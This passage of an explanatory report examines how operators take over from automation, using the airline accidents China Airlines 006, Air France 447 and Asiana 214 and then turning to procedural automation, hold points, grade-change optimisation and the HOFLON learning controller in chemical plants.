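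At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster. The control wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, which removed even the correction the autopilot had been making. The 747 rolled onto its back and fell 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. In cloud, the captain couldn't tell which way up he was. He regained control at 9,500 feet, after he saw the horizon. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

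The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his reliance on the autopilot. He had been advised in training to disconnect the autopilot when engine trouble began, but he did so 3 minutes and 40 seconds later. The NTSB thought he would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had been holding the wheel. This is plausible, because he would have felt the force he needed to keep the wings level. It was after 2 a.m. in Taipei, but the NTSB decided that fatigue did not explain his mistakes.

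The same engine had lost power on two other flights that week, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and carried on. The fault was therefore manageable, and this crew had several minutes to deal with it. The autopilot hid the growing problem, much as the polystyrene reactor's temperature controller hides dirt in the cooling jacket.

### Air France 447, 2009: control without warning

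Air France 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night on 1 June 2009. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the automation disconnected. The times in the table come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

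| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right seat says he has the controls, and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain comes back |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

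An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The A330's computers normally prevent this by limiting what a pilot can do with the stick. After the airspeed readings failed, the computers switched from this "normal law" to an "alternate law" without the protection. One copilot read the change aloud, but according to FlightGlobal, it is not certain that either copilot understood what it meant. The copilot who was flying kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

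The left display gave false readings for only 29 seconds, and it had been correct again for 15 seconds when the continuous stall warning began. The display in front of the copilot who was flying probably took about half a minute longer to recover. By then the aircraft was close to a stall, and the ice was no longer contributing to it.

The stall warning then became misleading. After 54 seconds, it stopped because the measured speeds were so low that the computers treated them as invalid, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm would have concluded that he had made things worse. The level reading at Texas City similarly misled the board operator by falling as the tower filled.

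The copilot had taken control within a second or so, which would be an excellent result in a study that measured only the time to take over, but he did not correctly understand what the aircraft was doing. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* lists the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, or with doubtful airspeed, as one of the BEA's findings. But the training records that the BEA published show that all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous year or so. The records are consistent with the finding because the BEA's criticism was about high altitude, where the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is much narrower, and the pilots had not practised the fault there.

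### Asiana 214, 2013: a mode nobody noticed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying was new to the 777 and training as a captain on it. The pilot beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot was observing. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the aircraft was too high, and the trainee selected an automatic mode that he expected to bring it down faster.

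This mode flies to whatever altitude the pilots have set. Less than a minute earlier, the Flight Safety Foundation explains, the trainee had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and he had apparently forgotten. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers alone and doesn't control speed.

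HOLD was meant to let pilots make a temporary change in thrust just by moving the levers. Roger Cox, an investigator at the NTSB, writes that on older aircraft they had to disengage the autothrottle first. The trainee did not know that moving the levers in this situation would end the automatic speed control, and none of the three pilots noticed the mode change on the display.

AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013* gives early figures for the crash, which killed three passengers. The aircraft was flying at 170 knots 73 seconds before impact, 134 knots at 34 seconds and 118 knots at 16 seconds. The correct approach speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft was at about that speed only briefly, near 500 feet, as it continued to slow down. The crew pushed the thrust levers forward with 8 seconds left. Jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust, and these had reached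 only about half power when the tail was about to hit the sea wall.

Before Asiana Flight 214 crashed, its autothrottle had stopped controlling speed. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors, the displays that show a pilot where to steer, and then turning one back on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, shows that this crew never had both off at the same moment. If they had, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed and held 137 knots, which would have prevented the crash. Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "that it was not designed to do" (Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*). The autothrottle was only part of the problem, as the NTSB also named fatigue, poor supervision and the crew's handling of the descent as causes.

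### How pilots lose track of modes

Sarter and Woods had described this kind of mistake in 1995 in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, which drew on their studies of airline pilots using automated cockpits. In simple devices, a mode error means doing something that would be right in a different mode, such as typing a descent angle when the device is set for a descent rate. They argued that advanced automation adds a second kind, in which the pilot fails to step in because they haven't noticed a mode change. The automation can change mode by itself, or as a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason. To avoid this second kind of error, pilots have to keep checking the mode even when they aren't doing anything, not just before they act.

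Automation can also fail to change mode when pilots expect it to. Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, whose pilots probably didn't realise that their 747 was still holding a fixed heading instead of following its planned route. The flight strayed off course, and a Soviet fighter shot it down.

Modes that leave the engines at idle had caused trouble long before Asiana 214. Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013) describes the 1990 crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore, which killed 92 people after the aircraft descended too fast in such a mode. The article also reports that British investigators examined data from more than 2,300 ordinary flights and found that an autothrottle warning had lasted for more than nine seconds in 2.5% of them, or nearly 60, which suggested that the pilots hadn't noticed it. The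 survey mentions no crash among those flights. Unnoticed changes in the automation are evidently common, and usually harmless because something else reveals the problem in time.

The same error can happen in a plant. Suppose the polystyrene operator briefly moves the cooling valve by hand, and the agent responds by giving up control of the valve until someone gives it back. If the only sign is a small label on the screen, the operator may assume that the agent is still holding 130 °C. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what a cockpit display should convey, including what the automation is aiming for, whether it is close to a limit and whether its data are valid. Each of these would have helped one of the three crews. However, the list is based on accidents, not on an experiment that compared displays.

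### Which skills pilots keep

Bainbridge warned that manual skill fades without use. Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots had kept most of their skill at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as working out where the aircraft was without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on these tasks, but this is a correlation in a small group. Nobody had tested the pilots before they spent years with automation,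 so the study can't show how much skill any of them had lost.

The accidents fit this pattern fairly well. The copilot of Air France 447 could move the stick but didn't recognise the stall. Bramble, who worked on the Asiana investigation for the NTSB, described a similar problem in remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation. He said the thinking part of judging a descent by eye can waste away because precise electronic guidance does that work for pilots. But the NTSB also faulted the Asiana pilot's handling of the controls in its slides, so hands-on practice still matters.

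This suggests that a plant operator who has supervised an agent for years may still know how to set a valve but be slow to work out which one to set. The comparison probably overstates how much skill plant operators keep, though, because pilots fly by hand during nearly every takeoff and landing.

### What airlines and regulators changed

Six months before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet above the ground. The NTSB recommended that they take over earlier. It also asked the airline to observe new instructors as they supervise a trainee on real flights, and to reinforce the callouts that pilots make when they change an automatic setting.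 According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Asiana has since added approaches like the one in San Francisco to its training.

The BEA made 41 recommendations after Air France 447, many of them about training, simulators and cockpit design. In late 2013, the FAA adopted a rule that gave US airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, recovery from upsets (unusual attitudes or speeds that the crew did not intend), flying with unreliable airspeed, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. European regulators also introduced upset training. In a 2022 circular on managing the flight path, the FAA advised airlines to set out when pilots should practise flying by hand and to train monitoring as a separate skill.

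There is little direct evidence that these changes prevent accidents, because crashes of this kind are so rare. An airline industry that averaged three a year would have one or none in about one year out of five by chance, so a good year or two after a new rule doesn't prove that the rule worked. Aircraft, displays and warnings have also changed. After the British survey, for instance, the FAA ordered a better warning for when the 737's autothrottle disconnects.

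Simulator studies provide more evidence, and they support including surprise in training. Casner and colleagues reported in 2013 that airline pilots responded well to a stall or an engine failure when it was presented as it had been in training, but much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. In 2018, Landman and colleagues had one group of pilots practise control problems in a predictable way and another in a varied, unpredictable way. The second group coped better with a new problem in a surprise test. Both studies measured performance in a simulator soon after training, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

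Training can also do harm. An American Airlines A300 broke up over New York in 2001 after the copilot swung the rudder hard from side to side in another aircraft's wake. The NTSB found that the airline's upset training had contributed, partly because a simulator exercise gave pilots a false idea of how the aircraft would respond. If Casner's results are right, pilots who spend an hour hand flying with every display working are practising the skill that fades least. Asiana's new visual approaches are probably a better remedy, because the pilots have to judge the descent for themselves.

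### Takeover times in cars

Researchers have timed takeovers far more often in cars than in aircraft. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers who were in no danger took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked. Steady control can take longer, and Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. In two simulator experiments reported in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016), people reacted quickly to a braking car or a pedestrian, but often did not respond when the automation failed at low speed. In one experiment, the automation slowed the car to 11 km/h and switched off 12 to 20 metres before a red light, which left the driver four to six and a half seconds before reaching the light. These drivers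 had to intervene about every three minutes, so they had more reason to be ready than a driver on a motorway or an operator on a night shift.

### From the cockpit to the control room

Plant operators usually have more time than pilots. Air France 447 was on the edge of a stall 46 seconds after the handover, whereas the polystyrene reactor could hold its temperature for 40 minutes after its predictive controller dropped out on a hot afternoon. An operator can use that time to read trends and call a colleague, but only if they know there is a problem. The China Airlines crew had more than three minutes and still lost control. Feedback is also slower in a plant than in a cockpit, so an operator waits longer to find out whether a move was right.

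Plant operators are also more spread out than a cockpit crew. Asiana's three pilots sat within reach of one another, looked at the same displays and all missed the same word. A control-room operator can ask a colleague in the field to read a gauge on the vessel or look at a valve, which is a better check because it doesn't depend on the same screen. But the two then have to explain over a radio what each of them can see. This can be hard even face to face. When the captain of Air France 447 returned to the cockpit from resting nearby, the readings made no sense and neither copilot could tell him what had happened.

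A pilot who doesn't like an approach can go around, which means adding power, climbing away and trying again. Crews practise this, and it uses some fuel and takes a few minutes. They have to start in time, though, and the Asiana crew didn't start until they were below 100 feet. Shutting down a plant is similar, with the advantage that the safety instrumented system will do it automatically. But a go-around returns the aircraft to ordinary flight, while a shutdown leaves operators with half-reacted material in the reactor and a hazardous restart ahead. They have good reasons to hesitate, so engineers can't assume that they will shut the plant down whenever they are unsure.

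The biggest difference between pilots and plant operators is how much practice they get. An operator may go years between startups, and running the reactor by hand for an hour while the plant is steady does little to prepare anyone for one. Even long-haul pilots, who spend most of their time watching the autopilot, take off and land more often than that. The copilot flying Air France 447 had made 18 takeoffs and 16 landings, which is few for a pilot, in 368 hours of flying in the six months before the accident. Simulators can give operators some of the practice they lack.

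Airlines can also learn from each other's uneventful flights, as in the British survey. A company with 50 similar plants, each restarting once every two years, would need 92 years to collect records of 2,300 startups. But if each plant changed grade once a week, the company could collect records of that many grade changes in under a year and count how often an operator missed a change in what the automation was doing.

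## Can automation take the plant through the transition itself?

If the control system can run a startup from beginning to end, no operator has to take over partway through. Dow, the chemical company, began programming its plants to do this in the 1970s, according to *Automate Operating Discipline and Dynamic Alarm Management with State-Based Control*. Many other companies still automate mainly for steady running. Morgan writes in *Automating procedures in the continuous process* that people often manage the plant by hand until it reaches a steady state.

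In procedural automation, a program carries out the steps of an operating procedure. Software can also calculate how far and how fast to change the plant's operating conditions, which matters most in a grade change.

### Dividing the plant into states

In 2023, the International Society of Automation (ISA) published ISA-106, a standard for procedural automation in continuous plants. According to Robinson (2023), in *ISA-106*, the standard covers automated procedures for startups, shutdowns, abnormal situations and changes of feed or product. It also covers how these interact with manual procedures, but not the manual procedures themselves. The standard therefore mostly leaves out the work an operator does after a program aborts.

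Under an earlier ISA report, engineers define the command that starts each automated task, its steps, and the checks that show whether it succeeded. Engineers commonly organise these tasks using state-based control. They divide the plant's operation into states such as stopped, starting, production, stopping and fault, and the software is always in exactly one of them. Each state has its own setpoints, alarm limits and permitted moves, and the software leaves it only when certain conditions are met. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, gives the example of an ethylene furnace whose states include startup, normal operation, burning off carbon deposits and a safe standby.

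This solves some of the problems caused by setting up a plant only for steady running. In the polystyrene plant, the low-temperature alarm would stay off while the reactor heats up. The high-temperature alarm would move from 140 °C to 152 °C for the hotter grade and back afterwards, so nobody would have to remember to lower it. The temperature controller could also have a separate setting for startup. With *K* at 0.2 instead of 1, each correction early in a startup would halve the error instead of making the swings worse.

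Even the safety trips can depend on the plant's state. Morgan, who works for Siemens, describes a reaction that gives off a lot of heat and needs a higher temperature limit during startup than in production, along with a limit on how fast the temperature may rise. The safety instrumented system switched between the two sets of limits, so operators didn't have to apply and remove bypasses by hand. But if the software's state doesn't match the plant's, it applies the wrong limits. Measurements should therefore confirm each change of state, because a timer or a button can't show what the reactor is doing.

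### A startup with hold points

A hold point is a step where the sequence waits for a person to confirm that it may continue. The example below is a shortened startup for the polystyrene reactor.

| Step | Condition for continuing | Who continues the sequence | If the sequence stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the hand valves | A field operator has reported every position | Operator (hold point) | The plant can wait indefinitely |
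| Fill the reactor | Two separate gauges show the right level | Program | The plant can wait for hours |
| Heat to 90 °C | The temperature is steady | Program | The plant can wait for a while, because the reaction is slow |
| Test the cooling | The temperature falls when the cooling valve opens, and the equipment downstream is ready | Operator (hold point) | The plant can wait for a while |
| Heat to 130 °C, then switch the jacket to cooling | The cooling holds the temperature steady | Program | The reactor may overheat |
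| Run to the off-specification tank | The laboratory confirms the grade | Operator (hold point) | The plant keeps making plastic it can't sell as normal product |

The operator approves the startup's continuation at the three hold points (human-in-the-loop) and supervises it between them (human-on-the-loop). *Eliminating Difficult Start Ups with State Based Controls* (2012) also describes a startup that runs automatically, with the operator approving its continuation at intervals. Three approvals in a whole startup are far fewer than the 12 an hour that overloaded the operator's queue.

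Hold points work best where the process can wait for an operator who is slow to respond. The sequence has none between 90 °C and 130 °C, because the reaction would continue during the wait. The first hold point is there because the control system can't detect the positions of the hand valves. Engineers could fit motors and sensors to all of them, but Control Global's *Continuous improvement of continuous processes* notes that a continuous plant doesn't need to automate every action in every state.

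### Calculating a grade change

In a grade change, the main question is which path a few setpoints should follow. Let *x* be how far the average plastic in the reactor has moved from the old grade (0) to the new one (1), and *u* the same measure for the plastic forming at that moment. With τ again standing for the average number of hours that material stays in the reactor,

change in *x* per hour = (*u* − *x*) / τ

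If the temperature goes straight from 130 °C to 145 °C, *u* is 1 from then on, and with τ at three hours the change takes nine hours, as before. An optimiser tries many temperature schedules in a model like this and picks the one that wastes the least plastic without breaking any limits. Here it would run the reactor hotter than 145 °C for a while, so that some plastic that flows too easily makes up for the stiff plastic still in the vessel.

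The table is based on three assumptions: the temperature changes instantly, the flow property varies in proportion to temperature, and the plant makes five tonnes an hour.

| Highest temperature | Time until *x* reaches 0.95 | Off-grade plastic | Margin below the trip at 160 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 °C | 9.0 hours | 45 tonnes | 15 °C |
| 150 °C | 3.7 hours | 19 tonnes | 10 °C |
| 155 °C | 2.5 hours | 13 tonnes | 5 °C |

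The first five degrees of overshoot save 26 tonnes, and the next five save only 6. Unless engineers give the optimiser a temperature limit, it will keep raising the temperature for ever smaller savings. The method also works only if customers test just the average, because the product is a blend of plastic that is too stiff and plastic that is too fluid.

Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) write in *HOFLON* that operators use the same method by hand and sometimes risk breaking limits. In an automated grade change, a model predictive controller usually carries out the schedule and corrects it as measurements arrive. The paper cites reports of grade changes that were 25% to 50% faster in polyethylene plants and 28% to 35% faster in large paper mills. These figures come from working plants, but the paper doesn't explain how the plants measured them. In paper mills, experienced operators still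 check the software's quality estimates, adjust setpoints between grades and step in when something goes wrong.

### Learning from earlier transitions

An accurate model of a plant takes a lot of work to build. Some companies don't have one, but they may have years of records. HOFLON, which Durkin and colleagues developed at Imperial College London and Shell, learns from such records without experimenting on the plant.

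It first gives every moment in the records a score for how well things went afterwards:

*G* = *r*₀ + 0.9*r*₁ + 0.81*r*₂ + …

Each *r* is the reward for one time step. It is higher when the plant is close to its target or moving towards it, and lower after abrupt control moves. With 30 minutes between steps, a reward five hours later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A program called the critic learns to predict *G* from the state of the plant and the action taken.

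While the plant is running, the controller looks for the action *a* that gives the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *λ*₁ × *φ*(*s*, *a*) − *λ*₂ × (change from the last action)²

where *s* is the state of the plant and *Q* is the critic's prediction. The last term discourages sudden moves, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much each penalty counts.

The middle term, *φ*, addresses a weakness of learning from records. Some of the critic's predictions for untried actions will be much too high, and an optimiser that maximises the prediction will tend to choose those actions. HOFLON therefore has a second program that compresses each combination of state and action into four numbers, then reconstructs the combination from them. *φ* is the size of the reconstruction error, which is small for combinations like those in the records and large for unfamiliar ones.

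Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on two simulated transitions. In one, a polymer reactor had to go from no polymer to 100 kg per cubic metre while staying near 77 °C. The controller set the feed of initiator, which starts the reaction, and the temperature of the cooling jacket. In the other, a paper machine had to raise the paper's weight from 64 to 102 grams per square metre and its ash content from 7% to 17%. The records for each transition came from 100 simulated runs under ordinary proportional-integral controllers with randomly varied settings.

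They ran HOFLON 100 times on each transition and compared it with the recorded runs and with implicit Q-learning, an established method that stays closer to the recorded actions. The results for the reactor were:

| Controller | Average total reward | Typical error in polymer content | Typical error in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 10,135 | 22 kg/m³ | 2 °C |
| Implicit Q-learning | 10,583 | 24 kg/m³ | 1.4 °C |
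| HOFLON | 13,044 | 19 kg/m³ | 1 °C |

HOFLON also earned a higher average reward than the best recorded run. On the paper machine, it kept ash and moisture closer to their targets than the other two, but was slightly worse at controlling the weight of the paper. Durkin and colleagues attribute this to the priority they gave each goal, which a mill could change. Each decision for the reactor took about a quarter of a second on a laptop, which is fast enough to control the transition.

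No expert took part in the tests, although the paper says these results show the potential to automate transitions "beyond current expert capability". The recorded controllers for the reactor ran at 30% to 100% of their base settings, so many were probably slower than a careful engineer would have made them. The tests also didn't include model predictive control, the method plants already use for grade changes.

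The reactor startup covered only part of a real one. It began with a full vessel at the right temperature, so HOFLON didn't have to fill or heat anything or work around a bypassed interlock. HOFLON also received the concentrations of all the chemicals in the reactor, several of which a plant would probably have to estimate.

A plant may not have enough records either. The study behind the paper-machine model included seven grades, which allow 42 different changes from one grade to another. A mill that made one change a week, with all 42 equally common, would need about 80 years to record 100 examples of each. Durkin and colleagues suggest training a single critic for many transitions, which would ease the problem, but they haven't tested it.

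The penalty for unfamiliar actions doesn't necessarily keep the plant safe. Operators at Texas City overfilled the tower in most of the recorded startups, so a controller trained on those records would have treated overfilling as normal. Durkin and colleagues recommend first running HOFLON alongside the existing controls without letting it act, and recording what it would have done.

Alhazmi's grade changes were also simulated, and Yokogawa hasn't said whether its AI at Yokkaichi handles startups.

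### When a sequence stops halfway

In Chemical Processing's *Interest Builds In State-Based Control* (2014), Huffman, of the supplier ABB, says the main pitfall of procedural automation is that engineers are unlikely to plan for every abnormal situation. When something unforeseen happens, the sequence may stop at a point where no operator would have chosen to take over.

*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes an older accident at a batch reactor in England. The designers had programmed the computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all its outputs unchanged. The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it detected low oil in a gearbox, so it held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through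 the relief valve. No component had failed, and the software did what its specification required.

Restarting a sequence from the middle can be just as dangerous. In 2010, a pipe burst at a refrigerated warehouse in Theodore, Alabama, releasing more than 14 tonnes of ammonia and sending 32 people to hospital. CSB's *Key Lessons for Preventing Hydraulic Shock in Industrial Refrigeration Systems* (2015) traces the accident to an interrupted defrost. The automatic sequence was supposed to send hot ammonia gas through a freezer's cooling coil, release the pressure slowly, and only then let cold liquid back in.

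After a seven-hour power cut, an operator dealing with equipment problems cleared an alarm, which reset the control system in the middle of a defrost. The software skipped the pressure release and opened the valves to the cold side. The hot gas condensed so suddenly that the shock broke the pipe. The program had always contained this error, but nobody had noticed because an uninterrupted defrost always released the pressure first.

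CSB recommends restricting who can override a sequence. It also recommends programming the system to treat a coil in defrost as still under pressure after any interruption, and to release that pressure before doing anything else. The second remedy is stronger because it works even if an authorised person makes the same mistake.

Engineers therefore need to decide, for every step, what the plant should do if the sequence stops there. If the polystyrene startup stops while the reactor is filling, closing the feed is enough. If it stops on the way to 130 °C, the program should apply full cooling and bring the reactor back to a temperature where it can be held. Emerson's *Change Your Board Operator to a Process Manager with State Based Control* (2020) describes a similar state for a tripped reactor. The program cuts off steam and feed, turns the cooling fully on and opens a vent, while the units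 downstream recirculate their material until the reactor is ready again. This gives the operator time to find out what went wrong, provided the failure hasn't disabled the cooling or the measurements the program needs.

### Lost practice and fewer missed steps

Automating startups also removes practice in the operation that people already perform least, so Bainbridge's argument is strongest here. If the sequence stops at the fifth step, the operator who takes over may never have done that step by hand. Huffman suggests simulator training and periods of running the plant with the automated procedures switched off. He also advises companies to accept that shutting down is sometimes the best choice.

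The main argument in favour is consistency. A crew that does each of 100 steps correctly 99.5% of the time will get all 100 right in only about 61% of startups, if the mistakes are independent. Automating a step such as removing a bypass eliminates the risk that a tired operator will forget it, but any mistake in the program's design will recur every time it runs. Before the program can run, someone also has to write down how the best operators do each step, which can reveal shortcuts and out-of-date instructions. Lydon adds in *ISA-106, Procedures for Automating Continuous Process Operations* that automating the predictable steps frees operators to deal with unexpected problems. At Texas City, an operator with fewer routine steps to perform might have had time to compare the flows in and out of the tower.

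Nearly all the published results from working plants come from companies that sell the technology. Beebe, head of the supplier ProSys, told Chemical Processing that one plant had cut its startup from 36 hours to 12. He also said that a disturbance at a refinery that used to force a shutdown and restart lasting 8 to 12 hours now affected production for only 15 to 45 minutes. He didn't name either plant or say how many startups he had compared. The refinery result may matter more for safety, because avoiding a shutdown also avoids the startup after it.

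Emerson cites an analysis in which highly automated plants had fewer unplanned events than less automated ones, even when the automated plants had more alarms, but it doesn't say how many plants were included. Companies that spend more on automation may also spend more on maintenance, which would reduce unplanned events too. None of these suppliers reports how many accidents or missed steps a plant had before and after it automated its startups.

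They also disagree about the cost. Habibi, of the supplier PAS, said that state-based control can add up to 40% to the cost of engineering and configuring a control system, while Beebe said most of that pays for design work the plant should have done anyway. Huffman recommends automating a few procedures at a time. A plant that did so could start with a grade change it makes often, which would give it enough runs to compare within months, whereas collecting enough startups might take years.

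## What makes a handover safer?

Engineers and researchers have proposed many ways to help an operator take over from automation. They have tested only some of these on professionals, and even fewer in control rooms. For each one, the table gives the test that came closest to those conditions.

| Measure | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Displays that explain the automation | Licensed nuclear crews | Helped with small automatic functions, but not with automation that ran procedures |
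| Asking before control changes hands | Army aviators, on a simplified task | They understood the situation better than when the computer switched without asking |
| Letting people choose what to automate | Students and other novices | They handled faults no better |
| Short spells of manual control | People in a simplified flight simulation | They noticed more automation failures afterwards |
| Unpredictable simulator exercises | Pilots | They coped better with a surprise soon afterwards |
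| A fixed format for briefings | Hospital doctors | Fewer medical errors |
| An extra adviser | Nuclear crews | No general improvement |
| A stable holding state | Nuclear operators, as part of a larger trial | They were unsure what to do while the automation waited |
| Warnings that give the time left, handing over loop by loop, and oversight that changes with the plant's state | No direct test | Only recommended |

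### Displays that explain the automation

Suppose an interlock keeps the polystyrene reactor's feed valve shut while the cooling flow is low. An operator who doesn't know this may press the button several times and then suspect a broken valve. A label beside the valve reading "blocked: low cooling flow" would clear up the confusion. Human-factors researchers call this transparency, meaning that operators can see directly what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has.

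Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews on full-scope nuclear simulators. In the first two, crews appeared to benefit from displays that showed what interlocks, controllers and other automatic functions were doing at the level of individual components. In the third, automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson warned designers not to assume that transparency works for automated agents.

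An agent is more like the procedure automation than like an interlock. An interlock follows a rule that fits on a label, but an agent running a grade change has a plan, a forecast and reasons for both, all of which may change while the operator is reading them. A plant can't use the first two experiments as evidence that an explanation screen will make its agent safer. The third experiment doesn't prove that explaining an agent is useless, since another design might have worked.

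More information can also do harm. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, cite a 2009 experiment from the same research, probably the third, as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011) includes slides from a Norwegian forum about what may be the same automation, an agent at Halden that started up a simulated nuclear plant. Its display showed the current step and the planned ones. The operators liked the design and trusted the automation more, but they did worse at detection in the test. If operators trust an agent more but notice less, their approval of its display is a poor reason to install that display.

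The best-known model for explaining agents, which comes from US military research, sorts information into three levels: what the agent is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the model and found that task performance sometimes improved, but the results for workload and situation awareness were mostly weak or inconsistent. Studies also put different information at the same level, so they weren't really testing the same design.

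In a newer experiment, displays that explained the automation's state and reasons raised aviators' workload and lowered their understanding of the situation. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators simultaneously respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel between tanks. A program could automate one of these tasks when it calculated that an aviator had too much to do. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations only on request or in selected phases. However, the aviators had to respond within seconds, while a plant operator often has several minutes to read.

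At the other extreme, designers can hide the automation completely, which makes sense only if nobody will ever have to take over from it. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of a car's stability control, which corrects a skid without explanation. Boeing took the same approach with MCAS on the 737 MAX and left it out of the flight crews' manual, so the pilots in the two crashes were fighting a system they couldn't see.

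A reasonable compromise for a plant is to show on the ordinary screens who controls each valve and which limits are active, and to keep the agent's forecast and reasons one click away. If the agent learned from data, those reasons may be a simplified account of calculations that nobody fully understands. Skraaning and colleagues think such an account could still help operators judge the agent's decisions, but even an explanation that is easy to follow may not describe the real cause of an action.

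### Regular manual control and adaptive automation

An FAA design standard requires designers to give people an active role at every level of automation, because people can't stay aware passively. One way is to switch the automation off at set times.

In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy ran a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, people missed most of the automation's failures. Some of them then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, this group noticed significantly more failures than people who had never taken the task back.

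This is good evidence that a short period of manual control can restore attention, at least within a session, but we can't infer much from it about whether operators keep the skills needed for a startup. Each period also adds two handovers. If 20 operators each did one a week, the plant would have 2,080 extra handovers a year, and even if only one in a thousand went wrong, there would be about two failures a year. A simulator or a loop that can't do much damage is therefore the best place to start.

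In adaptive automation, the division of work changes with circumstances, such as the operator's workload. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, found that two triggers for this change had consistently improved performance in laboratory studies. These were the operator's own decision and a measure of engagement based on brain activity. They ruled out the brain-activity measure for control rooms because the equipment was too intrusive.

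Oxstrand and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people could decide what to automate. In the first, psychology students ran a simplified process in which a pump failed to start when a valve opened. Those who could hand any of four parts of the job to the automation did about as well as those who chose from actions it offered. The second was the Idaho experiment described earlier, where free choice helped in normal running but not with faults. These results contradict earlier studies that favoured letting people choose. Oxstrand and colleagues suggest that the simplified process and inexperienced participants in their experiments may explain the difference, and they call for tests with experienced operators.

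Vogl and colleagues also compared sessions in which the program automated a task without asking with sessions in which it suggested the change and the aviator decided. When the aviators had the choice, they kept a much better understanding of the situation and relied on the automation more appropriately. This supports having an agent ask before it takes over work from an operator. The finding is less useful when an agent is forced to hand work back to the operator, because an agent that has failed can't wait for consent.

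### Practising startups and half-finished sequences

Operators can practise a startup on a simulator many times in the years between real ones, and the rehearsals can also improve the procedure. According to Engineer Live's *Smart tech to deliver fastest upstream start-up*, the supplier ABB rehearsed the startup of Norway's Aasta Hansteen gas field on a simulator and made many improvements before the real one. The aim was to replace more than 1,000 manual interventions with a few buttons. This is the supplier's account, and it covers how well the automated sequence runs rather than how well people take over when it stops.

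To practise taking over, a crew needs exercises that begin partway through a procedure. An instructor could run the polystyrene startup automatically, stop it at a step the crew doesn't know in advance, and hand over the plant with the jacket still heating and one interlock bypassed. The crew would have to find out what the program had completed, stabilise the reactor and decide whether to continue. In some exercises, the program should also report a step as complete when it isn't. The pilots who practised unpredictable problems did better in a surprise test, which is a good reason to vary the exercises. However, nobody seems to have tested this with process operators taking over a half-finished startup.

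The simulator has to behave realistically when the plant is cold, partly full or contains half-reacted material. A model built to reproduce steady running could teach operators the wrong response. It's also hard to judge who is ready. Marcano and Komulainen describe the assessment of industrial operators as very controversial in *Constructive Assessment Method for Simulator Training*. For these exercises, a plant could at least record how long the crew took to stabilise the reactor and whether they found every unfinished step.

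### Giving the operator more time

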